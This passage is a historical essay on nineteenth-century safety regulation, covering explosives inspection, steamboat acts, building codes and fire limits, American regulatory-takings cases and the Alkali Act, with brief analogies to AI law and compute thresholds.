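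The law did contain a slow remedy for buildings that stood too near something outside the factory. An inspector could warn the owner of the problem. The owner could still leave the building where it was, with the neighbours bearing the risk, but if it later blew up, the owner could rebuild only where the Home Secretary allowed.

Under section 43 the Queen, acting on her ministers' advice through an Order in Council, could also ban the manufacture, import, storage, carriage or sale of any explosive so dangerous that public safety required it. She could make the ban absolute or allow exceptions by licence. Ministers could therefore end a whole line of business without a new Act. But even an absolute ban could not stop anything that a continuing certificate allowed, which protected existing owners where a ban would have cost them most.

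### What counted as an explosive, and who was exempt

The old Acts dealt mainly with gunpowder. According to Hansard, Earl Beauchamp, who took the Bill through the Lords, complained that whole groups of explosives had no rules for manufacture, storage or transport. Parliament had passed a separate, temporary Act about nitroglycerine in 1869, but it could not keep passing a new Act for each explosive discovered.

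Section 3 of the new Act listed known explosives, such as dynamite and guncotton. It then added "every other substance, whether similar to those above-mentioned or not", that people made or used to produce a practical effect by explosion, or a firework effect, so an inventor could not escape the Act by changing the recipe. Because the definition depended on a substance's purpose, it did not cover substances that exploded only by accident. Cross confirmed that the Bill did not cover petroleum, although the *Tilbury* had carried six barrels of it. Section 104 filled part of this gap by letting ministers add any substance that was specially dangerous because it could explode or because making it could cause an explosion.

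A definition this wide could have stopped chemists from doing research. Section 4 therefore exempted anyone making "a small quantity" of gunpowder for a chemical experiment and not for practical use or sale, and section 39 extended the exemption to other explosives. A licensed factory could also make a small trial batch of a new explosive similar to its usual one, if it told the Home Secretary immediately afterwards. The Act did not define "a small quantity", but the exemption was still fairly safe, because a gram of nitroglycerine in a laboratory can injure the chemist but will not destroy the surrounding buildings. The exemption would be much harder to justify for an experiment that could do as much damage as the finished product.

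Section 97 exempted the government's own factories, magazines and ships, as the Act of 1772 had exempted mills on Crown land, although the risk of an explosion did not depend on who owned the factory. After an explosion at the Royal Gunpowder Factory at Waltham Abbey, a minister from the War Office, the department responsible for the army, chaired an inquiry, which reported in 1894. Majendie, the chief inspector, was a member, so the army made use of his knowledge, but the Act gave him no right to enter the factory beforehand and order changes.

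### The inspectors

The Act of 1875 let the Home Secretary appoint salaried inspectors, as Majendie had urged. Parliament had already tried this arrangement for chemical works in the Alkali Act 1863. Section 54 of the 1875 Act barred anyone from serving as an inspector who made, stored, carried or traded in explosives, was in partnership with someone who did, or held a patent connected with an explosive. Parliament paid the salaries, so the inspectors did not depend on fees from the factories.

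An inspector could enter a factory, magazine or store by day or night and take samples, which he had to pay for. Anyone who obstructed him could be fined £100. Section 56 probably gave him his most useful power, because it let him act on new hazards before Parliament had legislated for them. If he found something "unnecessarily dangerous or defective" that no rule covered, he could order the owner to fix it. An owner who neither complied nor went to arbitration in time could be fined up to £20 a day.

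Inspectors learned about hazards partly from accidents. A factory had to report every fire or explosion to the Home Secretary at once, even if nobody was hurt. If someone died, the coroner generally had to adjourn the inquest until an inspector or another representative of the Home Secretary could attend and question witnesses. The Home Secretary could order a formal investigation in open court, with power to summon witnesses and documents, and he had to publish its report.

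The *1902 Explosion Report* shows how inspectors used these powers. Powder had exploded in a store above a workshop, and one man died about 48 hours later. The inspector also worked out who else might have died, a danger not reflected in the death count. The side street was normally full of children, but they had gone to a fair outside the town, and the workshop was empty because it was Saturday evening.

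Section 73 dealt with unlicensed places. With a magistrate's warrant, issued on sworn evidence, a constable or local officer who had reasonable cause to suspect an offence could force his way in and search. In an emergency where waiting for a warrant might endanger life, a written order from a senior police officer or a government inspector was enough, but the searcher then had to send the Home Secretary a full written account. Government inspectors needed only reasonable cause. New York's Act of 1788 had been stricter about searches, except during a fire.

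The official text of the *Explosives Act 1875* (1993) shows that its inspection provisions, sections 53 to 57, lasted almost a century until a statutory instrument of 1974 repealed them.

### Did fewer people die?

Beauchamp told the Lords that explosives had caused 64 serious accidents and 129 deaths in England and Wales from 1868 to 1870, or 43 deaths a year. According to a digest of the British inspectors' figures that the U.S. Naval Institute later published, accidents in the "manufacture and use or abuse" of explosives killed an average of 41.4 people a year over a ten-year period under the Act.

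Those two numbers are hard to compare, so they are weak evidence that the Act achieved almost nothing. Beauchamp counted serious accidents in two countries of the United Kingdom, while the inspectors counted accidents of every size and may have covered a larger area. The industry was also growing. The same digest shows that the number of factories rose from 108 to 123 and their workforce grew by 31 per cent, from 7,484 to 9,820. The digest criticizes the inspectors for not publishing production figures, which would have shown whether explosives were becoming safer per ton.

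The inspectors' later reports distinguish places the Act controlled from places it didn't. Hopler (2006), in *Journal*, a periodical for explosives engineers, reprints the report for 1903, when accidents in manufacture killed five people, fewer than the average. Hopler (2007), also in *Journal*, reprints the report for 1905, when accidents killed 50 people, 43 of them while using explosives or in other circumstances that the Act did not control. By May 1923 the inspectors could report the first year without a fatal accident in any factory under the Act, according to the Evening Post's *Accidents Avoided* (1923). In the same year, 52 people died in illegal manufacture or in conditions outside the Act.

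Factories had clearly become safe by the standards of the trade. The explosions at Stowmarket and Birmingham together killed 81 people, equal to sixteen years of deaths at the 1903 rate. It is harder to say how much of the improvement the inspectors caused, because no separate figure is available for factory deaths before the Act and a few large explosions can dominate any short run of years. The report for 1903 also credits managers with making safety improvements themselves. There was only one prosecution that year, and the inspectors praised the owners' "perfect readiness" to fix defects. The low number of deaths suggests that the owners really were fixing them, although a lenient inspectorate might have given the same praise.

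The deaths outside the factories show the limits of licensing. The Act regulated explosives from the mill to the shop, but mostly not beyond that. A few hundred factories and magazines were easier to inspect than every miner's home. People resented the rules that did reach further. In 1881 an MP told the Commons that miners felt strong antagonism towards a rule against making cartridges at home. The Home Secretary replied, according to Hansard, that an inspector, Major Ford, considered the rule very necessary.

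### Three attempts at steamboat inspection

Congress regulated American steamboats under its power over commerce rather than a police power, so the Steamboat Acts are evidence about how inspection works but not about how far a state could restrict property.

On 25 April 1838, all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded after she left the landing at Cincinnati. Newspapers and a citizens' committee counted about 150 dead or missing, out of perhaps 280 passengers. Congress passed the first Steamboat Act that July. It required an inspection of every boat's hull and boilers but did not define how sound or safe they had to be, and it required owners to carry "suitable" lifeboats without saying how many. Federal district judges, who knew little about boilers, chose the inspectors, and standards varied from one district to the next.

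The Act also barred inspectors with a financial interest in making steamboats. This made good inspectors scarce, because most people who understood steamboats had invested in them. A rule against conflicts of interest requires experts from outside the industry, and when Britain adopted a similar rule in 1875, it could find them in the army. Boxer, who ran a government ammunition laboratory, and Majendie were both artillery officers who had learned about explosives without going into the trade.

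On 28 July 1852 the *Henry Clay* was racing another boat down the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats. At least seventy people died in the wreck. Running without a licence was a crime under the 1838 Act, so the boat probably had one. If so, an inspector had considered two lifeboats suitable. Congress passed a stricter Act thirty-three days later. It listed the materials a boiler could contain and required a hydrostatic test, in which inspectors pump water into the boiler to see whether it holds under pressure. It also set how many lifeboats and life preservers a boat had to carry, limited the working pressure and made pilots and engineers pass an examination. It did not forbid racing, and it still relied on local officials to apply the rules.

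The steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis on 27 April 1865, killing more than 1,700 of the more than 2,400 people aboard. Most of those aboard were Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. It was the deadliest maritime disaster in American history. Corrupt and fragmented enforcement had let the boat sail with a poorly patched boiler and far more people than it was built to carry. The boilermaker had at first refused to fit the patch without more extensive repairs.

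In 1871 Congress created a central Steamboat Inspection Service, which could make safety rules, examine officers, investigate accidents and limit the number of passengers on a boat. Its inspectors had to meet the same qualifications everywhere. The Coast Guard took over its work permanently in 1946.

The three disasters are only weak evidence that vague rules failed, that precise rules failed for lack of enforcement, and that a central service finally succeeded. They are the worst accidents of their periods, and a fair test would compare deaths per passenger or per voyage before and after each Act. By that measure the 1852 Act may have done well, even though the *Sultana* sank while it was in force. The *Sultana* was also carrying soldiers under military contracts at the end of a civil war, when any inspection system might have failed. The history does show that the *Henry Clay* could sail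 with two lifeboats when the law required only "suitable" ones, and that a detailed boiler standard did not help the *Sultana*'s passengers when nobody made the crew obey it.

### The red flag law

British lawmakers also worried about steam on the roads. The Locomotive Act 1865 required three people to work any road vehicle not pulled by animals, one of whom had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. The speed limit was four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and a driver who broke the rules could be fined up to £10. Parliament waited until 1896 to raise the limit to fourteen miles an hour and let light motor cars travel without a person walking ahead. Later writers blame the law for Britain's loss of its early lead in motoring to France, Germany and the United States, and some writers on AI now use it as a warning.

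The rules made more sense for the vehicles of 1865. Traction engines weighed up to fourteen tons, and one member of Parliament described nine-foot-wide engines on twelve-foot lanes. Grey, the Home Secretary who had just sent Boxer to inspect the powder mills, said fatal accidents had already happened. But the speed limits had no scientific basis. Another member, Acton Ayrton, thought an engine doing ten miles an hour in London would obstruct traffic less than one doing two. Railway companies and owners of horse-drawn carriages stood to lose business to faster engines, and they had lobbied for tight limits.

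The claim about Britain's lost lead is weaker than its popularity suggests. Benz and Daimler, both Germans, introduced the petrol engine to the public between 1882 and 1886, so for most of its first twenty years the Act restricted heavy steam engines, not anything like a modern car. It clearly held back petrol cars for about ten years, not thirty. It may have discouraged British engineers from developing lighter steam vehicles before then, which would make the loss larger, but a British firm in 1880 might have failed for other reasons. The usual account also leaves out the people the law protected from being run over.

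The Act does show the problem with fixing a rule to a technology that is still changing. A one-ton motor car and a fourteen-ton traction engine had to obey the same limits because both moved without a horse. Critics attacked the law throughout the 1870s, but Parliament did not free the motor car from those limits until 1896, and the inventor of a light, safe car in 1890 had nobody to apply to for an exemption. The definition in the Explosives Act was just as broad, but an explosives manufacturer could propose terms to fit its own factory, try out a new product in a small batch, and apply to amend its licence without waiting for Parliament.

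## Building rules, harbour lines and who bears the loss

An explosives manufacturer could propose safety terms for its own factory, but a person building a house or a wharf usually had to follow fixed rules about walls, streets and boundary lines. An owner whose plan broke a rule had to change the plan, even if it was safe. In *Commonwealth v. Alger*, Shaw held that the owner of a Boston wharf could be punished for building past a harbour line, although his wharf obstructed no one. American judges then disagreed for more than a century about when owners who lose money under such rules should be compensated.

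### Brick walls and wooden houses

London had required brick or stone since the Great Fire of 1666. According to the *History of Building Regulations*, Acts of 1707 and 1709 banned timber cornices and required a brick parapet rising two and a half feet above the garret floor. The *Fire Prevention (Metropolis) Act 1774* sorted every building in the capital into seven "rates" and fixed wall thicknesses for new work in bricks and inches. The first rate included houses worth more than £850 or covering more than 900 square feet, as well as breweries, sugar refineries and turpentine works of any size.

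On the upper floors of a first-rate building, outside walls had to be at least 13 inches thick, and party walls, which separated one building from the next, had to be 17½ inches thick. Owners therefore had to spend most on the walls meant to keep a fire from spreading to the neighbours.

The Metropolitan Buildings Act 1844 replaced these rules. According to the London Metropolitan Archives' *Metropolitan Buildings Office*, it covered a much larger area, required new streets to be at least 40 feet wide, and banned buildings taller than the width of the street. According to the preamble, which Chambers and Tattersall's *Laws Relating to Buildings* reprinted for builders in 1845, narrow streets caused both bad air and a risk of fire. The Act also limited warehouses to 200,000 cubic feet unless party walls divided them. Like a limit on gunpowder, this restricted the size of any one fire.

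Parliament expected builders to avoid the Act by moving just outside its boundary, as the Sands brothers' powder in Brooklyn had gone unregulated because it was just outside the area the rules covered. Section 4 therefore let the Queen in council extend the rules to any place within twelve miles of Charing Cross. One stated reason was that the Act itself would encourage speculative building beyond its boundary.

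Enforcement went badly. Builders rushed up houses before the rules took effect in January 1845. A warehouse near St Paul's reportedly held more than a million cubic feet with no party walls, and some warehousemen claimed that the limit did not apply to them because they divided goods for trade rather than simply storing them. According to Hansard, an MP complained in 1846 about a man who only wanted to alter a pigeon house, but whose dispute with the district surveyor had gone all the way to the "official referees", who ruled on such cases. In 1855 Parliament abolished the Metropolitan Buildings Office, which ran the system.

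The Act put the whole cost of a dangerous building on its owner. If a surveyor certified that a building was ruinous and a danger to passers-by, the owner had fourteen days to begin repairing it or pulling it down. If the owner did neither, the City authorities or the parish did the work, sold the materials to pay for it and charged the owner for any shortfall.

### American fire limits

American towns still had many wooden houses, so they concentrated on stopping people from building more. They set fire limits, which were boundaries around the town centre within which new buildings had to be brick or stone. In 1795 the Pennsylvania legislature let Philadelphia forbid new wooden houses, shops, warehouses and stables east of Tenth Street, and the city passed an ordinance the next year. The city prosecuted Philip Urbin Duquet, who argued that it could not proceed by indictment and that the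 legislation was unconstitutional.

In *Respublica v. Duquet* (1799), Edward Shippen, the state's chief justice, rejected both arguments. He spent most of his short opinion on the form of prosecution. He wrote that a conflict with the constitution "must be evident indeed" before judges could strike down a law, and that the court saw none here. He did not explain why, and he did not mention compensation. The court gave the fire law the benefit of the doubt but did not explain how far such a law could go. Later courts mostly agreed that a city could forbid wooden buildings, according to Putney's *Establishment Of Fire Limits*, a chapter of a popular legal handbook.

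Fire limits usually left existing wooden buildings standing, which gave owners a reason to enlarge an old building instead of building a new one. William Douglass, a tenant in Philadelphia, raised a wooden blacksmith's shop by four feet on one side and ten on the other, extended its lower storey by nine inches, and turned it into a cabinetmaker's shop and warehouse. He called this a repair. In *Douglass v. Commonwealth* (1830), Judge Smith answered that repairing a building means restoring it to what it was. If enlargements counted as repairs, he wrote, an owner could raise a huge wooden factory on top of an old ruined shed.

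Chicago drew its first fire limits in 1845. According to the Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Fire Limits*, the rule banned new wooden buildings within the boundary and major repairs to old ones. Brick and stone were usual for commercial buildings but expensive for workers' houses, so the limits burdened workers and pushed cheap housing out of the centre. Some residents petitioned to extend the boundary to particular streets, while others objected to extensions or asked for exemptions.

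The great fire of 1871 left about 100,000 of Chicago's 300,000 people homeless, according to Coluccia and Squiccarini. Wealthy residents then demanded a citywide ban on building in wood. Working-class homeowners, particularly German immigrants on the North Side, resisted because they could not afford brick. The council compromised in 1872 by exempting much of the North Side. Many people rebuilt in wood even where it was banned, which the Encyclopedia of Chicago says made the ban "a hollow act of city governance". After another large fire in 1874, the ban covered the whole city.

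Destructive city fires became rarer in richer countries during the nineteenth century. Building rules were not the only reason, because rising incomes also let people choose brick and larger plots. Coluccia and Squiccarini argue that public policy after a disaster can redirect technology while supporting growth. That would make the long-run cost of Chicago's ban smaller than its opponents feared, though later growth would not have helped a family that had to rebuild in 1874.

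### A wharf that blocked nobody

Cyrus Alger owned land on the South Boston shore. Under a colonial ordinance of the 1640s, he also owned the tidal flats in front of it, out to the low-water mark or 100 rods (1,650 feet), whichever came first. He could build there as long as he did not stop boats from reaching other people's land. In 1847 the legislature drew a line across the flats and made it a misdemeanour to build a wharf beyond it. Alger then added a triangular piece to his wharf beyond the line.

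In *Commonwealth v. Alger*, both sides accepted that Alger had built his wharf on his own flats, within the 100 rods, and that it did not obstruct navigation. Shaw called these facts the most favourable a defendant could have. A ruling against Alger would therefore mean that the state could punish an owner who had harmed nobody.

Shaw first accepted Alger's claim that he owned the flats outright. Some people had read the colonial ordinance as giving only a revocable permission to use them, and Shaw spent nearly half of his long opinion rejecting this reading. The state therefore could not win by arguing that the land had never been Alger's.

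Full ownership did not settle the case, because even a full title carried an "implied liability" to regulation. Shaw reasoned that an orderly society needs this liability and that all property in Massachusetts came directly or indirectly from a government grant. He added that the liability weighed more heavily on the shore than elsewhere, because the ordinance had reserved a right of passage for boats and the public already used the water that covered the flats. He saw "little occasion" to restrain the owners of inland farms. Because Shaw thought shore land was a special case, *Alger* may not support the same restrictions on all property.

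Shaw refused compensation to the owners of gunpowder stores and smallpox hospitals because the state was only stopping a harmful use, not taking the property for itself.

Alger's wharf, by contrast, injured nobody, so Shaw needed a further argument to justify prohibiting it. He relied on the value of having a definite line.

Shaw started from Alger's existing duty not to block ships, which was a public nuisance even without the 1847 Act. But a court would have to decide separately whether each wharf blocked them, which Shaw thought difficult, if not impracticable, and a ruling on one wharf gave no guidance about the next. The legislature could therefore set a precise limit, as it could for powder magazines. A court then had to decide only whether the wharf stood beyond the line. Letting each owner argue that his wharf was harmless would bring back the inquiry that the line was meant to avoid.

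Shaw supported this with old laws about fish. In 1633 Israel Stoughton built a mill dam on the Neponset River, and for more than 170 years nobody made its owners provide a passage for migrating fish. In 1805 the legislature appointed a committee with power to require one. The state's highest court ruled that the owners had always held the dam subject to the public's right to have fish pass, and that the government's long neglect had not ended that right. The new law only specified what the owners' existing duty required.

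The harbour line applied to every owner along the same shore, and Shaw wrote that the objection would be "much more formidable" if the state had restrained only one of them. A single long wharf could slow the current and leave mud at neighbouring wharves, so each owner gained something when the others stopped at the line. The Act's penalties did not apply to any part of the wharf that Alger had finished before it passed, because punishing him for something that was lawful when he did it would be unconstitutional.

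### The owner who can prove the act is safe

An owner in Alger's position might accept all this and still ask why a rule meant to prevent obstruction should apply to a wharf that everyone agrees obstructs nothing. An example with invented numbers shows when Shaw's answer works.

Suppose 100 owners want to extend their wharves, and each extension is worth $200 to its owner. Ten of the extensions would obstruct ships and cost the port $3,000 each. A harbour line that stops all 100 costs the owners $20,000. Holding a separate trial for each extension, at $100 a trial, costs $10,000. If the courts stop only five of the ten harmful extensions, their owners lose $1,000 and the five that are built cost the port $15,000. The total is then $26,000, so the line is better, although it stops 90 harmless extensions.

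If the courts could identify all ten harmful wharves, the trials would still cost $10,000 and the ten owners would lose $2,000, for a total of only $12,000. The line would then be the worse choice. Shaw's argument is therefore strongest where nobody can cheaply tell safe acts from dangerous ones, and it weakens as tests improve. A compute threshold, which applies an AI law to a model based on how much computation was used to train it, depends on the same reasoning.

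A legislature can also keep the line and let owners apply for permission to cross it. Owners then have to justify an exception, and those who would gain little from one will not bother to apply. In London, the *Metropolis Management Act 1855* forbade building beyond the regular line of a street without the written consent of the Metropolitan Board of Works. The preamble to the 1844 Building Act had also provided for relaxing the fixed rules where they were impracticable or would needlessly harm the building trade.

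Officials who can grant exceptions can give them to friends or, as happened later under San Francisco's laundry ordinances, refuse them to an unpopular group. Exceptions also fail where acts are harmless one at a time but harmful together. Twenty wharves might narrow a channel even if each alone would leave plenty of room for ships, and every owner could prove that his own wharf would make little difference. Shaw came close to this point in his remarks about mud and currents, but he did not rely on it.

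### The gravel at Chelsea

Five years before *Alger*, Shaw decided the case of William Tewksbury, who had carried sand and gravel away from his own beach at Chelsea, near Boston. An 1845 statute forbade anyone to do this, with a penalty of up to $20 for each offence, because the beaches sheltered Boston harbour from the sea. Tewksbury argued that the legislature could not stop him from using his own gravel unless it paid him.

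In *Commonwealth v. Tewksbury* (1846), Shaw ruled against the beach's owner. He reasoned that digging by an owner would damage the harbour as much as digging by a stranger, and that the state was preventing an injury, not taking the beach. He cited Plymouth as evidence of the danger. The sea had broken through a protective beach there, perhaps because people had cut down its trees, and the state and federal governments had spent heavily on repairs.

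But Shaw knew that some earlier Massachusetts beach laws had provided for compensation, especially those that stopped owners from mowing or grazing their land, though many others had not. He found it "extremely difficult" to say in general which restrictions called for payment and decided only the case in front of him.

The legislature paid Tewksbury anyway. In 1846 it lifted the ban on part of his beaches and gave him $500, because the law had "unnecessarily debarred" him from using his land. The legislature was admitting that it had restricted more of the beach than the harbour needed, an error the court had left it free to make. It was not paying him for the restrictions that were needed. Even so, the case shows that a legislature could still pay compensation after a court had refused to order it.

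### Houses blown up to stop a fire

Officials sometimes destroyed a sound building to save others. On 24 December 1849 a fire spread through San Francisco, and John Geary, the alcalde (a magistrate who then acted as mayor), had a house blown up to stop it while its owners were still removing their goods. The owners sued Geary personally, claiming that they could have saved more if he had waited. They won at trial.

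In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the California Supreme Court reversed a judgment for the owners of a house that Geary had ordered destroyed during a fire. It held that the right to destroy a building in the path of a fire came from necessity, not from the state's power to take property for public use, so the owners had no constitutional claim to payment. The court found that the house would have burned anyway, so Geary's order caused less loss than it appeared to. It added that an official who destroyed property without real necessity would be liable, and that the legislature could provide compensation.

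A Massachusetts statute made a town pay for a building that officials pulled down to stop a fire if the demolition worked, or if the fire went out before reaching the building. In those cases the owner had most clearly given something up for other people. An owner whose building would have burned anyway got nothing.

In *Bowditch v. Boston* (1879), the United States Supreme Court applied this statute to a building blown up during the Great Boston Fire of 1872. The Court refused compensation because the statute required the fire engineers to give the order jointly, and they had not. Without the statute, the Court said, the common law gave the owner no remedy against someone who had acted from real necessity. The owner bore the loss because officials had made a procedural mistake that the owner could not have prevented.

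These demolitions need a different justification from fire limits. The owner of a brick house in the path of a fire has done nothing dangerous, so the principle that nobody has a right to injure others does not apply. The lack of time and the size of the loss prevented justify the demolition, but neither is a reason to leave the owner unpaid after the fire is out.

### A brewery and a brickyard

Peter Mugler's brewery in Salina, Kansas, did not receive the protection Shaw had given to what Alger built before the harbour line. Mugler built it in 1877, when brewing was lawful, and it was worth $10,000. Kansas then banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol for drinking, and the building was worth at most $2,500 for any other purpose.

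In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) the United States Supreme Court upheld the ban even though it provided no compensation. Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for the Court, reasoned that Kansas had not taken the building, because Mugler still owned it, could sell it and could use it for anything lawful. A state that stopped a use of property to protect health, morals or safety did not have to pay for the owner's loss, however large.

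Harlan's reasoning resembles Shaw's but goes further. Kansas destroyed most of the value of an investment Mugler had made when brewing was legal, although it did not punish him for what he had brewed before the ban. The harm was also more disputed than that of a blocked harbour, because many people regarded a brewery as an ordinary business and its presence alone endangered nobody.

*Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915) went further. J. C. Hadacheck had bought about eight acres of land with a bed of good clay outside Los Angeles. He built kilns and made bricks there before most of his neighbours arrived. The city grew, annexed the area and then banned brickmaking there because of the smoke and dust. Hadacheck claimed that the land was worth about $800,000 as a brickyard and no more than $60,000 for anything else, a loss of more than 92 per cent.

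The Supreme Court upheld the ban. Justice Joseph McKenna wrote that private interests standing in the way of a city's progress "must yield to the good of the community". He noted that Hadacheck could still dig the clay and make bricks elsewhere, though Hadacheck said that this would not pay. The smoke was a real nuisance to people living nearby, but it had become one largely because they had moved there, so the city was protecting their choice of home at his expense.

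### When regulation goes too far

The Court changed course in *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922). A coal company had sold the surface of some land in 1878 but kept the coal beneath it, and the buyer accepted the risk that mining might make the ground sink. In 1921 Pennsylvania banned mining that would damage houses this way, and the Mahons, who owned the house on the land, used the new law to try to stop the company.

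Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held that the law was unconstitutional without compensation. He accepted that government "hardly could go on" if it had to pay for every fall in property values, but he held that a regulation that went "too far" was a taking. This is the origin of the idea of a regulatory taking. Courts applying Shaw's rule asked what kind of use the law had stopped, and Holmes added the size of the owner's loss as one factor to consider.

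Holmes distinguished an earlier case in which Pennsylvania had made neighbouring mines leave a pillar of coal along their boundary. Each mine lost coal but gained protection if the mine next door flooded, which he called an "average reciprocity of advantage". The coal company got nothing comparable from protecting the Mahons' house, and the Mahons or their predecessors had paid less for the land because it came without a right of support.

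Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that stopping a dangerous use was never a taking and that a court should compare the company's loss with the value of all its property, not just the coal it had to leave behind. If a law makes a company leave a tenth of its coal in the ground, the loss is 100 per cent when measured against that tenth, but 10 per cent when measured against all the company's coal. In 1987 the Court upheld a later Pennsylvania law against subsidence by five votes to four, and the majority measured the loss against the companies' coal as a whole.

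*Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) set a firmer limit. David Lucas paid $975,000 in 1986 for two beachfront lots to build houses on. Two years later South Carolina banned permanent houses on that part of the shore, and a trial court found that the ban had made the lots worthless. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, held that a state must compensate the owner when it removes all economically beneficial use of land, unless existing property or nuisance law already allowed the state to forbid that use.

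Scalia rejected Shaw's test because almost any restriction can be described either as preventing a harm or as providing a benefit. A ban on beach houses, for example, can be said to prevent erosion or to give the public a natural shore. He still left room for the older cases. He wrote that the state would not have to pay a company ordered to remove a nuclear power station found to stand on an earthquake fault, and he cited *Bowditch* for the rule that the state need not pay for property destroyed to stop a fire. He also suggested that owners of goods, unlike owners of land, should expect that a new regulation might make their goods worthless.

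American law on compensation now works roughly as follows:

- If the state takes over property for its own use, it pays.
- If it forbids something that nuisance law already forbade, or destroys property in a real emergency, it usually does not.
- If it removes all economic use of land for any other reason, it pays.
- If it removes only part of the value, a court weighs the size of the loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected and the kind of restriction. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978).

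Most safety rules fall under the last of these, and most owners who challenge them lose. Rodriguez (2024), in *The Shape of the Police Power in the Modern Era*, finds that the states' basic power to regulate has remained "largely undisturbed" despite a revival of interest in property rights, and that judges have interfered little with local control of land use.

### Should the owner pay for everyone's safety?

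Hadacheck lost more than nine-tenths of the claimed value of his land so that his neighbours could breathe cleaner air. If the whole city wanted the brickyard gone, the city could have bought it at a small cost to each taxpayer. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court described the constitutional guarantee of compensation as a protection against making a few people bear burdens that the public as a whole should bear. The objection is only about who should pay when the state stops a dangerous activity, not about whether the state may stop it.

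Shaw replied that nobody should be paid for giving up a use they had no right to make. That argument is convincing for a powder store beside houses, but less so for Alger, who lost a harmless extension so that the rule could be simple, or for Hadacheck, whose business became a nuisance largely because other people moved closer.

A better defence of the harbour line, and of many building rules, is that the owners they restrained also benefited from them. The economists Hornbeck and Keniston point out that landowners may ignore how their buildings affect their neighbours, and that poor buildings then discourage investment nearby. An owner who has to build in brick pays more but is less likely to lose the house to a fire next door. This defence fails when the restriction falls on one brewery or one brickyard, and it is weaker when the costs are unequal. Chicago's merchants would mostly have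 built in brick anyway, but a rule requiring it might have stopped a labourer on the North Side from building at all.

Defenders of uncompensated regulation also argue that if the state always bought out dangerous businesses, investors would have less reason to avoid them, and some might start one in the hope of being paid to stop. This is a good reason not to compensate people who invest after a danger is widely known. It is a weak reason to deny compensation to Mugler, unless a brewer in 1877 should have expected a ban in 1881.

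Refusing compensation does not always lead to better laws either. A legislature that pays nothing for a restriction has little reason to check whether it needs all of it, as Tewksbury's beach showed. Similarly, South Carolina ended the dispute in *Lucas* by buying the two lots for about $1.5 million, but once it had to bear the cost of keeping them empty, it resold them for building.

Massachusetts had found a compromise long before any of these cases. A 1741 law, which Shaw praised in *Alger* for its "just regard for private rights", required mill owners to open passages for fish in their dams. If a dam had been built under the old rules, before 1709, the public repaid the owner for the first cost of the passage, but the owner had to maintain it afterwards. Owners of newer dams paid for everything and had to count compliance as part of the cost of the dam.

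## Noxious trades: moving, confining and closing lawful businesses

The Massachusetts fish law of 1741 charged the owners of new dams more than the owners of old ones. English law also distinguished new businesses from old ones in the noxious trades, many of which turned slaughterhouse waste into goods. Tallow melters boiled down fat for candles and soap, bone boilers extracted grease and glue, and fellmongers stripped the wool from sheepskins. Chemical works supplied soda to the makers of soap, glass and textiles. Towns wanted the products but not the stench, the fouled water or the dead trees. Lawmakers responded by requiring consent before a works opened, confining a trade to one district, limiting chimney emissions, or closing the business.

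### Consent for newcomers

Section 112 of the *Public Health Act 1875* made it an offence to establish an offensive trade in an English town without the written consent of the urban authority, the local body responsible for sanitation. It covered six named trades, including blood boiling and tripe boiling, and any other "noxious or offensive" business. The fine for opening without consent was up to £50, plus up to 40 shillings (£2) for each day the business ran, or as much as £780 for a full year. The section set no grounds for granting or refusing consent.

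Parliament had used the same tool since 1848. The Irish Statute Book's *Public Health Act 1848* also listed slaughterers and set the same penalties. Both Acts required consent only for new businesses, so a tallow melter already boiling fat in the middle of town could carry on.

Under section 114, if the medical officer, two doctors or any ten inhabitants certified that an existing works was a nuisance or injured people's health, the authority had to take the complaint to a magistrate. The owner could escape a penalty by showing that he had used the "best practicable means" of dealing with the fumes. Otherwise he paid between 40 shillings and £5, and each later conviction doubled the previous fine, up to £200. An offender who started at £5 would reach the maximum on his seventh conviction. The court could also delay its decision while the owner installed better equipment. Section 115 allowed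 the authority to proceed against a works outside its own district, so building just across the boundary did not put an owner out of its reach.

Section 113 let the authority make byelaws to reduce the harm from offensive trades, but only those established with its consent. Old works that had never needed consent therefore escaped the byelaws too. Parliament closed this gap 32 years later with the *Public Health Acts Amendment Act, 1907* (Irish Statute Book, 1907), which extended the byelaws to offensive trades regardless of when they had started.

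### Ninety-five per cent of the acid

Neighbours could usually tell which bone boiler was making a smell, but damage from alkali works was harder to trace. These works made soda from salt by the Leblanc process, whose first stage gave off muriatic acid gas (hydrogen chloride). According to the Environmental Chemistry Group's *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate*, British works in the 1850s used about 250,000 tons of salt a year and released about 115,000 tons of the gas. Landowners who sued mostly failed because they could not prove which works had damaged their trees, or even that the gas had done it. Some people recommended the fumes as a protection against disease, according to the Environmental Chemistry Group's *Robert Angus Smith and the pressure for wider and tighter pollution regulation*.

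In 1862 the House of Lords appointed a select committee under Lord Derby. William Gossage, an alkali manufacturer, told it about a tower he had invented in 1836 that could condense nearly all the gas. The Alkali Act 1863 then required every Leblanc works to condense at least 95 per cent of the gas. The trade had agreed to the figure beforehand, and some manufacturers had helped Derby draft the controls. If every works in the 1850s had condensed exactly 95 per cent, 5,750 tons of gas would still have escaped each year.

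Robert Angus Smith, a chemist who had studied the air of Manchester, became the first inspector when the Act took effect in January 1864. He had four sub-inspectors for all of Britain. They had to measure how much of the gas each works condensed, and Smith insisted on chemical analysis because he might have to prove the result in court. But the inspectors could visit each works only occasionally, and a manager could let gas escape between visits. Alfred Fletcher, one of the sub-inspectors, addressed this problem with a sealed device that stayed in the flue and drew in samples over several days.

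The percentage was difficult to check because an inspector had to know how much gas the process had produced as well as how much had escaped. In 1874 Parliament replaced it with a concentration limit of one-fifth of a grain of muriatic acid (about 0.013 grams) per cubic foot of air leaving the works. An inspector could test that from a sample, but a works could lower the concentration by drawing more air up the chimney. Neither rule stopped total emissions from rising as the industry grew.

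Alkali works gave off other gases besides muriatic acid, and the 1874 revision also dealt with sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide. A fixed number suited muriatic acid, which Gossage's tower could remove almost completely. For other gases, the law came to require the "best practicable means" of preventing their escape. Histories often credit this standard to the 1874 Act, though the Environmental Chemistry Group dates its adoption to 1881, after a royal commission had discussed it. Smith and Fletcher argued that manufacturers should do what they could at once rather than wait for a final technical solution, and that every works could adopt a better method when somebody found one.

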